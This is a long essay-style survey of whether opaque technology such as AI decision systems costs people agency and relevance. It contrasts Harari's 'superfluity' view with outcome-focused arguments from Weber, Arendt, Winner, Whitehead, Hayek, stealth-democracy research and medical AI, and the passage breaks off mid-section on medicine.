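# Whether people lose agency and relevance when they cannot understand the technology that governs them

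## What it means for technology to be opaque, and for people to have agency and relevance

A system is opaque to a person who cannot understand how it works, whether because of secrecy, lack of training or the system's own complexity. Banks, hospitals and courts now use opaque computer systems to help decide who gets a loan, a treatment or bail, and people disagree about how this affects the applicants, patients and defendants. On the superfluity view, people who cannot understand the technology around them come to feel unneeded and lose their say. On the outcome view, people judge systems mainly by results and lose little by not understanding them. Both views rely on the terms "understanding", "control", "agency" and "relevance", which are easily confused, and much of the disagreement comes from writers meaning different ones.

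The question is older than computers. In *Science as a Vocation*, a lecture given in Munich in November 1917, the German sociologist Max Weber (1919) asked whether science had given his audience more knowledge of the conditions of their own lives than people had in what he called, in the language of the day, "savage" societies. He answered that it hardly had. Unless he is a physicist, Weber said, a man who rides the streetcar has no idea how it got into motion, and he does not need to know. He can count on how the car behaves and act accordingly. Weber thought the same was true of money, and bet that almost every economist present would give a different explanation of why it buys sometimes more and sometimes less.

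The passenger's example partly supports the outcome view, but Weber's conclusion is narrower. He argues that modern people are distinguished by the "knowledge or belief" that they could learn how such things work if they wanted to. They assume that no mysterious, incalculable forces are at work and that one can in principle master all things by calculation. Weber called this the disenchantment of the world. So the passenger is at ease both because the car behaves predictably and because he believes he could find out how it works. Weber did not ask whether the passenger feels small or loses any power through his ignorance. He went on to ask whether progress has any meaning beyond the practical and technical.

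### Kinds of opacity

How far Weber's second support still holds depends on why a person cannot follow a system. In *How the machine thinks*, Jenna Burrell (2016) looked at software that classifies and ranks people and messages, such as spam filters, search engines and credit scoring, and found three sources of opacity. The first is deliberate secrecy by a company or state, as when a lender does not publish its scoring formula. The second is technical illiteracy, since most applicants could not understand the formula's code even if the lender published it. The third is machine learning itself, in which a program derives its own rules from large numbers of examples. Those rules, and the scale at which they operate, can make the system impossible to follow even for a trained reader who has all the code.

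The sources of opacity matter because they call for different remedies. *Through a Glass, Darkly* (2020), by the legal scholar Simon Chesterman, gives a nearly parallel list of proprietary, complex and natural opacity. His shorter piece on the same theme, *AI's "Black Box" Problem*, adds that a court order can deal with the proprietary kind and experts with the complex kind. Natural opacity may need new forms of explanation. Failing that, people must either accept that some machine-made decisions have no explanation or keep those decisions away from machines. Weber's account fits the first two kinds better than the third, because a person facing a trade secret or a difficult formula can still correctly believe that somebody understands it, while a person facing a naturally opaque system may have nobody to ask.

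Vincent Müller's *Deep opacity in AI* (2025) classifies opacity by whom it affects. It uses the philosopher Paul Humphreys's definition, under which a process is opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all the elements of it that matter for knowledge. The same system can therefore be opaque to a customer and clear to an engineer. Müller calls opacity "shallow" when it affects only the users. For example, a bank turns down a credit card application and says only that the system has decided, although the bank could find out the reasons. "Standard" opacity also affects the experts. A neural network is a program that adjusts itself until its outputs fit the examples it receives, and its programmer does not really know which patterns in the data it has picked up.

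Müller calls opacity "deep" when even the best efforts of the best experts could not remove it. The example is a large collection of personal data. Analysts can establish what today's methods will extract from it, but not what a future method might extract or what combining it with another collection might reveal. More than once, organisations have released databases they thought were safely anonymous, and someone has found a way to identify the people in them. Most arguments about whether AI leaves people behind concern shallow and standard opacity. Deep opacity matters mainly for consent, because nobody can give informed consent to consequences that nobody can know.

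The bank's software differs from the streetcar in two other ways. First, it makes decisions about the applicant. Second, as Müller points out, a rejected applicant who asks "why?" wants a justification in terms of reasons, not just a causal story. A full diagram of the network would not provide that justification. An explanation, meaning an account that a non-specialist can follow of why a system reached a decision, might provide it, even if the applicant still knew as little about the machinery as Weber's passenger.

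The other difference is how easily users can notice a failure. Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025), in *Autonomy by Design*, observe that people use ordinary tools without thinking about them until they notice something has gone wrong, such as a visible crack in a shovel. Radiologists learn the known ways in which an MRI scan fails, and they pause the scan if the patient breathes at the wrong moment. Weber's passenger knows when the streetcar has stopped, but most AI systems give their users no comparable warning, so a wrong answer can look just like a right one. That weakens Weber's other support, predictability.

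In *Enchanted Determinism*, Campolo and Crawford (2020) conclude that deep learning, the branch of machine learning that uses large neural networks, does not fit easily into Weber's scheme because it works entirely by calculation, yet people talk about it as though it were magic.

### Understanding, control, felt control and relevance

People understand a system when they can follow how it works or why it reached a decision. They control it when they can change what it does or get its decisions changed. Felt control is a person's sense of having a say or an effect. People are relevant when they are needed by, or matter in, the economy and institutions they belong to. Agency is broader than any of these. It is the ability to act effectively on one's own life and on the arrangements one lives under. Agency depends partly on control, but control over one machine may add very little to it.

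Researchers also confuse the agency people have with the agency they feel. *How does HCI Understand Human Agency and Autonomy?* (Bennett, Metatla and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 161 papers from 32 years of research on human-computer interaction. Eighty dealt only with what the reviewers call material agency, roughly what people can do or influence. Another 46 dealt only with how much agency people experience, and just 33 discussed both. Few of the papers drew the distinction explicitly or gave a specific definition of agency or autonomy. *Exploring Collaboration Patterns and Strategies in Human-AI Co-creation* (2025), a review of research on people who make things together with AI, reports similar confusion but makes a different distinction, defining agency as forming an intention and control as the means of carrying it out.

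Each of the four can occur without the others. For example, a retired streetcar mechanic riding a streetcar home understands its motor thoroughly. But she cannot touch the controls and does not think she can, and the company filled her job years ago.

A person can also have control without understanding the technology, feeling powerful or being needed. The European Union's data protection law includes, in Müller's summary, a right to have a person decide. An applicant who has never heard of this right may have no idea how the bank's software scored her and feel powerless, and the bank may not need her business, yet she could reopen the case by writing a letter. Contestability, the practical possibility of challenging a decision and having it changed, is this kind of control. She has little of it while she is unaware of the right, and lawyers dispute how far people can enforce the law's related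 right to an explanation.

The best-documented case is that of people who feel in control when they are not. Bennett and colleagues describe two papers in which experimenters used electrical pulses to move people's muscles, making them respond to an event before they could have done so themselves. When the experimenters delayed the pulse slightly, but still pre-empted the person's own response, people felt more strongly that they had acted. *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (2026) describes the sense of agency as malleable and often fragile, and notes that people can feel an exaggerated sense of agency while their actual odds stay the same. A lottery player who insists on choosing his own numbers is an everyday example. For work done with AI, *Shaping AI's Beliefs Before It Generates* (2026) treats felt agency as something one has to ask people about,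 because it cannot be calculated from how the work is divided between person and machine.

Some crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online, are relevant but have little agency. Firms need their work, but Bennett and colleagues cite accounts of crowdworkers as "exploited cogs in other people's plans", from a site where these workers review those who hire them. People can also be both skilled and useful without having control, as in an earlier example from Weber's streetcar lecture. The assistant in a large research institute has skill, and the institute cannot run without assistants, but the state owns the equipment and the director manages the place as his own. Weber thought the assistant was as dependent on the director as a factory hand is on the management.

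The four are separable but not independent. Buijsman and colleagues discuss the Boeing 737 Max incidents, in which pilots sat at the controls without knowing what was failing in the aircraft or how to correct it. They had control on an ordinary day but lost it when they needed it. *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (2026) finds the same weakness in law. Rules such as the EU AI Act's provisions for high-risk systems require a human overseer but do not specify the conditions for that person's competence. How much a person has to understand seems to depend on what others expect of them when things go wrong. A passenger needs to understand very little, while a pilot needs to understand more, as does an official whose signature is supposed to be a safeguard.

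Giving up control over a task does not always mean giving up agency. In the survey behind *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), 66.2% of the usable answers described AI as a helper or collaborator, 48.0% described it carrying out work by itself, and 25.6% described both. Many respondents would hand over large parts of a task but keep the consequential decisions or the final approval. Bennett and colleagues found studies in which people accepted short-term restrictions to gain long-term freedom, for instance by blocking distracting websites to pursue their own goals. Buijsman and colleagues accept that a programmer who loses some ability to write code unaided may be no worse off if they produce better code with the assistant. They worry much more about people losing control over their decisions and values. The outcome view is strongest in cases like these, though the survey records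 what people would like to keep, which may differ from what they do keep once delegating becomes a habit.

### The chain of claims

With the terms apart, one can set out the superfluity view, whose best-known advocate is the historian Yuval Noah Harari, as a chain:

1. People do not understand the technology that governs them.
2. Because they do not understand it, they feel that they do not count.
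3. Because they feel that they do not count, they withdraw from public life or revolt.
4. Because they withdraw or revolt, they lose their say.

Defenders of the outcome view reject particular steps in the argument. They usually grant that people do not understand the technology, but deny that a feeling of not counting follows. They can cite the economist Friedrich Hayek's idea that people constantly benefit from knowledge they do not possess. Weber's passenger does not understand the streetcar, and nothing in the lecture suggests that he minds. One can also accept that the feeling follows but doubt its supposed consequences, since a person may feel very small in front of a tax authority's computer and still vote at every election. The step from revolt to losing one's say also looks weak, because people who revolt sometimes win a say they lacked. Whether they do depends in part on leverage,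 the power people have over rulers and firms that need their work, taxes, votes or obedience.

The chain could break in two ways that still leave reason to worry. First, people might lose their say without feeling that they do not count. If they cannot tell when a system has treated them wrongly, they will not complain, and they may be content even as they lose real control. Evidence that they are content therefore does not count against this possibility. Second, people might really feel that they do not count, but for a different reason. The retired mechanic understands everything and may still feel superfluous because nobody needs her. If that is the usual case, explaining the technology will not cure the feeling.

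Different kinds of evidence test different links in the argument. The easiest link to check is whether people understand the technology. Weber only made a bet about this, but researchers can ask people to explain how a system works and, for machine learning, ask the people who built it too.

Experiments are the best way to test whether not understanding a decision makes people feel that they don't count. Researchers can give everyone the same decision, explain it to only half, and compare felt control or procedural fairness, which is how fair people think the process was, apart from whether they like the result. This isolates opacity as a cause, but it captures only reactions to a single decision, while the superfluity view is about a person's whole place in society. Surveys come closer to measuring that larger feeling but are worse at identifying causes, because a respondent who feels powerless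 may also have lost a job and may distrust the government, and these influences are hard to separate. Research on perceived agency, such as *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026), likewise bears on felt control and leaves open how much control people actually have. Other experiments make people choose between an accurate system and an explainable one, to measure how much accuracy they will give up for an explanation. These bear directly on the outcome view's claim about what people value, but only indirectly on what happens to people who get the system they prefer.

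Withdrawal and revolt are behaviour, so evidence of them has to come from what people do, such as turnout, protest, complaints and refusals to use a service. The most useful cases are those where an agency automates its decisions in some places earlier than in others, because researchers can then compare people's behaviour between them.

Judging whether people lose their say requires facts about institutions, such as how often people challenge automated decisions and get them changed, and whether the official in charge can overrule the software and ever does. A questionnaire cannot settle the question, because people's sense of control can easily differ from their actual control. A satisfied respondent may be mistaken, like the muscle-stimulation subject. Over longer periods, the evidence is historical and consists of what happened to groups whose rulers stopped needing their work or obedience.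 These cases are few and differ in many ways, so they support conclusions about leverage much more weakly than experiments support conclusions about feelings.

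## The view that people become superfluous when they cannot follow the technology

The best-known short statement of the view that people become superfluous is *Why Technology Favors Tyranny*, an article Yuval Noah Harari adapted from his book *21 Lessons for the 21st Century* for the October 2018 issue of *The Atlantic*. Harari wanted to explain why liberal democracy was losing credibility. He thought its success in the twentieth century had depended on technological conditions that might not last, and that ordinary people could sense the change without understanding it in detail.

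### Harari's argument

Harari's argument starts by comparing a worker in 1938 with one in 2018. The worker in 1938 may have had a grim life in the Soviet Union, Germany or the United States, but he constantly heard that he was the most important thing in the world, and he saw himself in propaganda posters of heroic coal miners and steelworkers. Harari adds that this held for an "ordinary man" and not for, say, a Jew or a woman. The worker in 2018 hears excited talk of blockchain, genetic engineering and machine learning, and may well suspect that none of these terms is about him.

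Harari writes that twentieth-century workers revolted against exploitation and tried to turn their vital role in the economy into political power, which the people who made the Russian, Chinese and Cuban revolutions lacked. He suggests that many of those who voted for Brexit and Donald Trump in 2016, by contrast, still had political power but feared they were losing their economic worth, and were frantic to use the power while they had it. Future revolts may therefore target an elite that no longer needs the people. Harari thinks they may well fail, because "it is much harder to struggle against irrelevance than against exploitation."

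He leaves the reason mostly implicit. An exploiter needs the people he exploits, so a mine owner loses money when the miners stop working. If machines dig the coal, the owner loses nothing when the former miners stay at home.

Harari expects the problem to grow because AI competes with people in cognitive as well as manual skills, whereas earlier machines competed mainly in manual ones. He knows of no third kind of skill in which people will always have an edge. AI systems can also share what they learn. A health authority cannot instantly teach every human doctor about a new disease, but it could update billions of AI doctors in a split second. He therefore thinks it might make sense to replace all the people in some lines of work, even where a few of them still do the job better. He foresees a series of disruptions that will force people to retrain repeatedly. By 2050 there might be a "useless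 class", partly because some people will lack the mental stamina to keep learning.

People then lose their say in one of two ways. The first is coercion, because the technology that makes people economically irrelevant may also make them easier to monitor. Harari describes a Palestinian labourer who, in October 2017, posted a photograph of himself beside a bulldozer, captioned "Good morning!" in Arabic. Facebook's software mistranslated the caption as "Hurt them", and Israeli forces arrested him, then released him when they discovered the error.

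The second way involves no force. People find that algorithms serve them well in choosing films and routes, and later perhaps careers and spouses, and they eventually lose the ability to make many decisions for themselves. Elections might continue as a facade while the public has less and less actual control. Harari starts from the outcome view's premise that people go by results, and describes how satisfied users could lose their agency because of it, without necessarily feeling superfluous.

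### Anders: ashamed of being born

The idea that people feel small beside their machines is much older than AI. It is a main theme of *The Obsolescence of the Human* by the German-Jewish philosopher Günther Anders, published in German in 1956 and in English only in 2025. Anders called the feeling "Promethean shame", after the Titan who gave fire to humankind. Jason Dawsey (2026), in *Prometheanism & Human Obsolescence*, describes it as the shame people feel when they encounter machines and machine-made goods and realise the limits of their own bodies. Anders even thought that industrial workers longed to overcome those limits to meet the demands of production.

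A passage reproduced in Desperado Philosophy's *Promethean Shame* (2026) explains how an achievement of the human species can humiliate its members. Modern products, Anders wrote, are just "there". People see them as things they can or cannot afford and take no pride in having made them, so the products seem like proof of the buyer's insufficiency. Someone who sees a computing machine at work for the first time mutters that it is incredible what the machine can do, and feels uneasy in his own skin, instead of exclaiming how clever we are to have built it.

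This adds a psychological mechanism that Harari's article lacks. But Fabio Grigenti, in *Günther Anders*, defines the shame as what people feel when they see the embarrassingly high quality of the objects they have made, so it does not come from failing to understand them. An engineer who knows exactly how a calculator multiplies can still feel outclassed by it.

Anders's second idea, the Promethean gap, comes closer to opacity. It is the gap between what people can make and what they can imagine or feel. His main example was the hydrogen bomb, whose makers could not adequately imagine what it would do. Political Theology's *On the Soul and Its Discontents* applies the idea to AI, arguing that people faced with ChatGPT or even a spell checker go blank and defer almost automatically. The bomb's physicists understood perfectly well how it worked, though, so the gap in that case concerned its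 consequences.

Anders also insisted that the gap affects everyone, whatever their rank. Dawsey, writing for a socialist magazine, objects that treating it as a universal failing hides the conflict between workers and the people who own the machines. Anders's claim also sets him apart from Harari, who describes angry voters with an elite to blame, because there is no such elite if technology outpaces everyone equally.

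### Arendt: two separate threats

In the prologue to *The Human Condition* (1958), the political theorist Hannah Arendt treats people's inability to understand technology and their replacement by automation as separate threats. Harari later conflated the two.

The first threat comes from the natural sciences. Scientists can demonstrate their truths in mathematical formulas and prove them by building things that work, but they can no longer express them in ordinary speech. If this is permanent, people will be unable to think and speak about things they can do. They would then become slaves to their know-how more than to their machines, at the mercy of every gadget that is technically possible.

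Arendt sees this as a political problem because people make sense of their common life by talking to each other. For the same reason, she distrusted the political judgment of scientists, who move in a world where speech has lost its power. This is probably the best argument that opacity is harmful in itself. Even if everyone had a job and felt useful, citizens could not deliberate about something nobody could put into words. But the argument applies only to opacity that would remain after full disclosure and expert help.

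The second threat, which Arendt thought was nearer, was that automation would empty the factories, probably within a few decades. Her timetable was too short, but her worry does not depend on it. She did not object to freedom from labour itself, which was once a privilege of the few. But she thought modern society had come to glorify labour, so much that even presidents and kings saw their offices as jobs, and had forgotten the higher activities that would make the freedom worth having. It faced the prospect of "a society of laborers without labor". Her worry applies whether or not the labourers understand the machines that replace them.

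In *The Origins of Totalitarianism* (1951), Arendt used "superfluous" in a much darker sense, writing that totalitarian regimes strive for "a system in which men are superfluous". Such regimes pride themselves on needing nobody's convictions or help, and they used the concentration camps to destroy people's capacity to begin anything of their own accord. Terror, rather than ignorance of technology, makes people superfluous in this sense, so applying the word to a loan applicant who does not understand a credit score stretches its meaning considerably.

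Arendt thought the attempt to make people superfluous reflected how superfluous modern masses already felt in ordinary life on an overcrowded earth. She wondered how many of them, under a constant threat of unemployment, would go along with a policy of regularly eliminating "surplus people". Her warning is about what people who feel unneeded might accept, for others as well as for themselves. This goes beyond Harari's worry, which is mainly that such people will lose out.

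Arendt gives some grounds for disagreeing with him on that last point. She held that power always comes from people acting together, and that isolated people are powerless by definition. If she is right, people the economy does not need could still have power as long as they could organise.

### Winner: too complex to steer

Of the older writers, the American political theorist Langdon Winner comes closest to claiming that people lose their say simply because they cannot understand the technology. In *Autonomous Technology* (1977) he argued that ignorance was growing along with knowledge. Measured by how much of the available knowledge a person lacks, ignorance rises whenever specialists learn something new. The writer Arthur Koestler had called modern man an "urban barbarian" who refuses to take an interest in how his taps and light switches work. Winner accepted the description but did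 not blame people for their ignorance, because nobody could learn more than a tiny part of what they would need to know. His point qualifies Weber's account of the streetcar passenger, who could find out how the car worked but could not do the same for everything else he relied on.

Winner distinguished between complexity that people can see and complexity that electronics conceal. In an old-fashioned bank, clerks handled each step of a transaction, and a customer could at least watch them and ask questions. When a computer carries out the same steps, the customer cannot see them.

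Winner also considered the obvious reply, which is close to the outcome view, that people can simply use the end products. On this view, nobody has to understand airlines to take a flight, and not needing to leaves time for other things. Winner answered that people who do a great deal with technology may still have almost no influence on how it is designed and run, or on what it is for. He thought the consumer movement confirmed this. Its members demanded safe, reliable products, and he suspected that they would happily lose interest once they got them. He conceded, though, that complexity seems to pose no problem as long as the systems work, and that the trouble comes when they fail and nobody knows where to begin.

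Winner's most vivid case is that of Kaiser Wilhelm II. On August 1, 1914, the Kaiser had just ordered Germany's armies to mobilise when he heard that Britain might keep France neutral. He told his chief of staff, General Helmuth von Moltke, to stop the advance to the west. Moltke answered that this was impossible. A single army corps, out of forty, needed 6,010 railway cars, and the timetable had taken a year to prepare. The historian Barbara Tuchman, from whom Winner takes the story, points to evidence that the army could have halted the plan, but the Kaiser did not know enough to challenge his general effectively. He was far from superfluous, yet he lost control of his own army for an afternoon because he did not understand its plan. The episode supports the view that not understanding a system can lead directly to losing control of it, without the person first feeling useless.

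Winner also disputed the claim, popular among technology enthusiasts, that technology made everyone interdependent. He pointed out that a household depends on the electricity company, but the company would hardly be affected by losing that household. This is close to Harari's point about elites that do not need the people. It is a separate problem from not understanding the technology, because the imbalance would remain even if every customer understood electrical engineering.

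Winner treated incomprehension and dependence as separate problems. One of the rules he tentatively offered for building technology was that non-experts should be able to understand a system immediately. Another was that a system is worse the more dependence it creates. A technology can satisfy the first rule and fail the second. For example, everyone in a village may understand its only well and still be unable to do without it. Winner thought his proposals had utopian overtones. He put more hope in an experiment in which groups of people would agree to disconnect a technology such as the car or the telephone for a while, study what they missed, and then decide whether they wanted it back.

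### Two causes in one argument

Comparing Harari with these older writers shows that he combines two causes of revolt. The voters he describes do not understand the new technology, and they fear that the economy no longer needs them. Their lack of understanding makes them uneasy, but he attributes their revolt almost entirely to the fear. John Fanning's review *The Future's Bovine* (Dublin Review of Books, 2018) finds the same combination in *21 Lessons*, which traced recent political upheavals to people's awareness that life was passing them by and their growing bewilderment about technological change.

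The worker of 1938 knew his furnace, but he probably had little idea how a radio worked or how the price of steel was set. On Harari's account, he still felt like the hero of the future. Ignorance of such things therefore cannot by itself explain why workers felt less important by 2018. A defender of the view could reply, with Winner, that there was more to be ignorant of by then. That may be true, but Harari's account depends on whether anyone still tells the worker that he matters.

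The poster is also weak evidence about feelings. It shows what governments wanted workers to believe, and Harari cites no survey for either year. In two of his three countries, the hero on the poster lived under a dictatorship. He may have felt relevant, but he had very little say, so feeling needed and having agency did not go together in the older arrangement.

Harari weakens his own case by conceding that most people in Birmingham, Istanbul, St. Petersburg and Mumbai were only dimly aware of AI, if at all, and that it was debatable how far the new technologies had caused the crisis of liberalism. Neither candidate in the 2016 American election directly addressed automation. Trump told voters that Mexicans would take their jobs and never mentioned algorithms. Not understanding AI can hardly make people feel superfluous if they have barely heard of it.

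One can repair the argument by supposing that people felt the technology's effects without knowing their cause. A worker can tell that there are fewer jobs like his and have no idea why. But then his grievance comes from the loss of work, and his lack of understanding at most determines whom he blames. The superfluity view usually gives lack of understanding a larger role than this, but the smaller role is still important because voters who blame the wrong people are unlikely to regain whatever say they have lost.

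The British public, at least, is no longer so unaware. In a King's College London survey of more than 4,500 people, reported by Euronews in May (2026), seven in ten were worried about the economic effects of job losses from AI, and one in five believed that mass unemployment could lead to civil unrest. They worried somewhat less about their own jobs, according to King's College London's *One in five Britons think AI will create civil unrest, study finds*. These people specifically fear that employers will not need workers, and learning how machine learning works would not obviously reassure them.

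Harari's main remedy in the *Atlantic* article is to keep too much data from ending up in too few hands. He also wants societies to spend as much on developing the human mind as on AI, but he does not propose that anyone explain the algorithms. The book puts more emphasis on understanding. Fanning reads it as saying that people must try harder to follow what is going on or leave the future to Silicon Valley.

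Harari later changed his mind about what AI is and began to treat its opacity as a separate problem. In 2018 he called AI a tool and a weapon, to be feared because it would probably always obey its masters. In his 2024 book *Nexus* he calls it an agent because it can make decisions and come up with ideas by itself. He also argues that democracy stops working if algorithms make more and more decisions in ways that voters cannot follow and therefore cannot challenge. He suggests that people who can no longer make sense of the world turn to charismatic leaders because a leader is at least a human they can understand. The argument about voters is stronger than the one about posters. The voters' position is closer to the Kaiser's than to the steelworker's, and the argument holds even for people who have secure jobs and think well of themselves. It also implies that voters' ability to challenge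 decisions needs protecting.

### Having no say

Kate Devlin, a professor of AI and society at King's College London, gives a more recent version of the grievance in *Down with AI doom* (2026), an article for *New Humanist*. People use technology, she writes, but others also use it on them, and they are increasingly frustrated at having no say in how it is shaped. She draws on a survey of 2,055 British adults, which the polling company Deltapoll conducted in June (Responsible AI UK, 2026). Seventy per cent felt it would be difficult or impossible for them to avoid AI. One respondent said there is a vast difference between no longer using AI and no longer being exposed to it.

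This complaint is mainly about consent, not either of Harari's two causes. Devlin's respondents might understand a chatbot quite well and be indispensable at work, and still resent that their employer or phone maker installed it without asking them. King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026) reports that 42% deliberately limit how much AI they use. In it, Devlin says that people need to be able to choose when AI is applied and to opt out where it matters. More explanation would help them use that choice well, but they would still need to be given it.

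Devlin also disagrees with Harari about what powerless people do next. She accepts that a feeling of powerlessness is increasing resentment of the big technology companies. But she blames that feeling partly on the belief that technology arrives and society has to adapt, which makes human decisions look inevitable. She argues that the public has numbers and spending power, and points to class actions over copyright, marches against data centres, and tens of thousands of letters to members of parliament about access to private data. Arendt identified power with this kind of acting together. The people involved have stayed in public life, and they acted without first learning how neural networks work.

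Her examples show people trying to get a say, but she does not report how often they succeed. Her appeal to consumer power is also hard to reconcile with her own survey, because customers can threaten to leave a company only if they have an alternative, and most of her respondents doubted that they could get away from AI at all. The lawsuits and the letters to politicians do not have this weakness, because people can use them even when they cannot give up the product.

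## The view that people care about results, not about how things work

Langdon Winner conceded that complexity seems to do no harm while a system works. The outcome view starts from that concession. Economists, political scientists and philosophers of medicine have each argued for a version of this view.

### Whitehead and the uses of not thinking

Alfred North Whitehead gave a much-quoted statement of this view in a chapter on mathematical symbols in *Introduction to Mathematics* (1911). He attacked the advice, common in copybooks and speeches, that people should always think about what they are doing. He held that civilisation progresses by adding to "the number of important operations which we can perform without thinking about them". He compared acts of thought to cavalry charges, which are limited in number in a battle, need fresh horses, and must be saved for decisive moments.

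One of Whitehead's examples is the symbol for zero. Anyone who writes fifty in Arabic numerals needs a mark in the empty units place to put the 5 in the tens column. Whitehead thought it extremely probable that the people who introduced 0 for this purpose had no definite idea of a number zero. Mathematicians later got much more out of the symbol by treating it as a number. For instance, writing equations with 0 alone on the right-hand side let them see which equations had the same form. People could use numerals without understanding zero, but they couldn't have developed modern algebra until somebody had thought about it.

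In *A review of Alfred North Whitehead's "Introduction to Mathematics"* (2024), the mathematician Thomas Hales reads Whitehead's remark as a forecast of automation. The remark fits automation imperfectly, because a schoolchild who multiplies without thinking can stop and work out why the method is right, while a person facing a bank's software usually cannot. Saving thought for the decisive moments also helps only people who can recognize them.

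### Hayek's tin

Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, quoted Whitehead's remark and applied it to society as a whole. He argued against central planning on the grounds that the knowledge needed to run an economy is scattered among millions of people. One person knows that a machine is standing idle, and another knows that a cargo ship is about to sail half empty. Such facts change daily, and statistics leave out the details that matter. Hayek therefore wanted to leave decisions to the "man on the spot". But that man also needs to know something about the rest of the economy, and Hayek asked how little would be enough.

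He gave the example of tin becoming scarcer, either because someone has found a new use for it or because a source of supply has disappeared. The users of tin need to know only that some of what they used to consume is now worth more elsewhere, so they must economise. They do not need to know which of these happened, where it happened or who wants the tin. If the cause is a new use, the few people who know about it divert supplies to it, and others notice the gap and fill it from other sources. The effect spreads to tin's substitutes, to the substitutes for those, and to everything made of tin. Tens of thousands of people end up using less tin, though perhaps only a handful know why.

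Suppose tin costs £10 a kilo, and each firm buys it until one more kilo would be worth less than £10 to that firm. Then a mine floods and the price rises to £12. A toymaker whose last few kilos were worth only £11 each replaces them with another metal. A cannery that would pay £20 a kilo rather than go without keeps buying. Once all the firms have adjusted, the last kilo is worth about £12 to each of them, so moving tin from one firm to another couldn't increase the total value. That is roughly the mathematical condition Hayek gives for the best use of resources: the rate at which people would exchange one good for another has to be the same in all uses. A planner could meet this condition only by finding out what tin is worth to every firm, whereas the toymaker helps to meet it by responding to the price, without having heard of the flood.

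Hayek called this the "economy of knowledge" and compared a producer to an engineer who watches the hands of a few dials. His argument is a serious objection to the view that people must be helpless inside a system they do not understand.

But Hayek's tin users keep control over their own decisions, which other people facing opaque systems lack. The toymaker decides for himself whether to pay more, change metals or make something else. He knows his own workshop better than anyone, and the market works only because he uses that knowledge. Hayek valued this, and wrote that nobody had yet designed an alternative that preserved people's freedom to choose their pursuits and use their own skill. A loan applicant can also see a single number, her credit score, but the bank acts on it. Hayek's argument therefore gives much better support to opaque systems that inform people's decisions than to those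 that make decisions about them.

He also admitted that good results had not made the price system popular. He considered it a misfortune that nobody had designed the system and that the people it guides usually do not know why they do what they do. Otherwise, he thought, they would have hailed it as one of the greatest triumphs of the human mind. Instead, some demanded "conscious direction". So even Hayek believed that not understanding a system could turn people against it, though it served them well.

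### Government that stays out of sight

The political version of the outcome view draws on the German political scientist Fritz Scharpf's distinction between input and output legitimacy. Citizens may have reason to obey a government because its decisions reflect what they want (input legitimacy), because its decisions solve their common problems (output legitimacy), or both. Scharpf linked the two to Abraham Lincoln's phrases "government by the people" and "government for the people". An independent central bank, for example, relies mainly on output legitimacy, since citizens do not vote on interest rates.

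Schmidt (2010), in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, argues that judging a government by people's wishes and by its results leaves out what happens in between. She calls this "throughput", which includes how accountable, transparent and open to consultation the process is. Opacity is a failing of throughput, so anyone who thinks that results alone can justify a government has to believe that opacity matters little.

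Scharpf's distinction concerns what justifies a government's power, not whether citizens mind having little part in it. Hibbing and Theiss-Morse (2002) concluded in *Stealth Democracy* that most Americans did not mind. They argued that a bigger role in political decisions is the last thing people want. In their account, people want democratic procedures to exist but to stay out of sight day to day, as a stealth bomber stays off radar. They want to know that they could hold the government to account if an issue mattered enough to them, and otherwise to get on with their lives.

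*The Perils of Voice and The Desire for Stealth Democracy* (Theiss-Morse, 2002) draws on focus groups from 1997 and a national survey from 1998. In the survey, 86% of respondents thought elected officials would help the country more if they stopped talking and took action, and 60% agreed that compromise is really just selling out one's principles. Nearly a third thought the government would run better if it left decisions to successful business people, and a similar share said the same of unelected, independent experts. Nearly half agreed with at least one of the two. A woman in one focus group had once attended a city council meeting because a class required it, but now that she no longer had to go, she stayed at home, where it was warm and she could watch *Wheel of Fortune*.

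Theiss-Morse traces much of this impatience to the mistaken belief that Americans share the same goals. Eighty per cent of respondents believed that Americans widely agreed on the country's most important problem, but only 6.5% gave the most common answer, crime. People who assume such agreement see government as a management job and suspect that special interests are behind any argument about it.

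*Stealth Democracy* suggests that many people are happy not to follow how decisions are made, but it denies that they care only about results. Hibbing and Theiss-Morse found that many people had vague preferences about policy but very clear ones about how government should work. Above all, people objected to decision-makers who used their position to benefit themselves. They were willing to leave the details to others as long as those people would not take advantage of them. Their willingness depended on trust in decision-makers' motives, which someone who judged only by results would not need.

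In an experiment by the same two researchers, some participants could tell a self-interested decision-maker what they wanted, while others could not. Those who had spoken were much more upset with both the outcome and the process. Theiss-Morse suggests that this is because someone who has made her wishes known can be sure that the decision-maker knew them and chose against her anyway. A hearing may therefore make matters worse if people suspect that the person listening is self-interested.

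Later researchers have questioned whether people want to be left alone. According to the stealth thesis, as Levine describes it in *who wants to deliberate?*, people would most like trustworthy, disinterested elites to govern them. Their second choice is referendums to keep corrupt elites in check, and their last is a participatory democracy that demands a lot of talk and work. Neblo, Esterling and colleagues (2010), in *Who Wants To Deliberate*, tested that last preference with two large representative samples. They asked people whether they would be willing to take part in political discussion and observed how people responded to a real invitation to deliberate with their own member of Congress.

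Willingness to deliberate was much more widespread than the stealth thesis suggests, and it was greatest among people who were less likely to take part in ordinary party politics. Neblo and colleagues think these people saw deliberation as a partial alternative to politics as usual. If so, people who stay at home may not be content to have no say. The woman who preferred a game show to the city council might have gone to a better meeting. Hibbing and Theiss-Morse had denied this, arguing that people dislike politics even in the best circumstances. Responses to a real invitation are stronger evidence than responses to their survey statements, especially one as easy to agree with as a call for less talk and more action. But accepting one invitation does not show that someone would take part regularly.

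*Are Stealth Democrats Really Committed to Democracy?* (2022) raises a more worrying possibility, that people who want less debate and more rule by experts may also favour authoritarian leaders. In its survey of 1,500 Americans in November 2018, nearly one in four strongly disliked debate and compromise and also strongly wanted to let unelected experts decide. On a scale from 0 to 1, support for this kind of government was 0.08 higher among respondents who were most uncomfortable with political disagreement than among those who were least uncomfortable, other things being equal. It was 0.38 higher among those most in favour of leaders who crack down on opponents and bend the rules for people like themselves than among those least in favour.

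Both sets of questions appeal to people who like decisive leaders, so the wording may account for part of the link. But the link still suggests that some people who seem content to leave government to others want it to take their side. They care about results, though rival groups of them cannot all get the results they want.

### Treatments nobody can explain

The best evidence for the outcome view comes from medicine, where researchers can measure results in trials. In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London argued that critics of opaque medical software hold it to a standard better suited to bridge-building. Engineers can explain why an arch will bear its load because they understand the causes involved fairly completely. Doctors often lack such knowledge. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and nobody is certain why lithium steadies people's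 moods.

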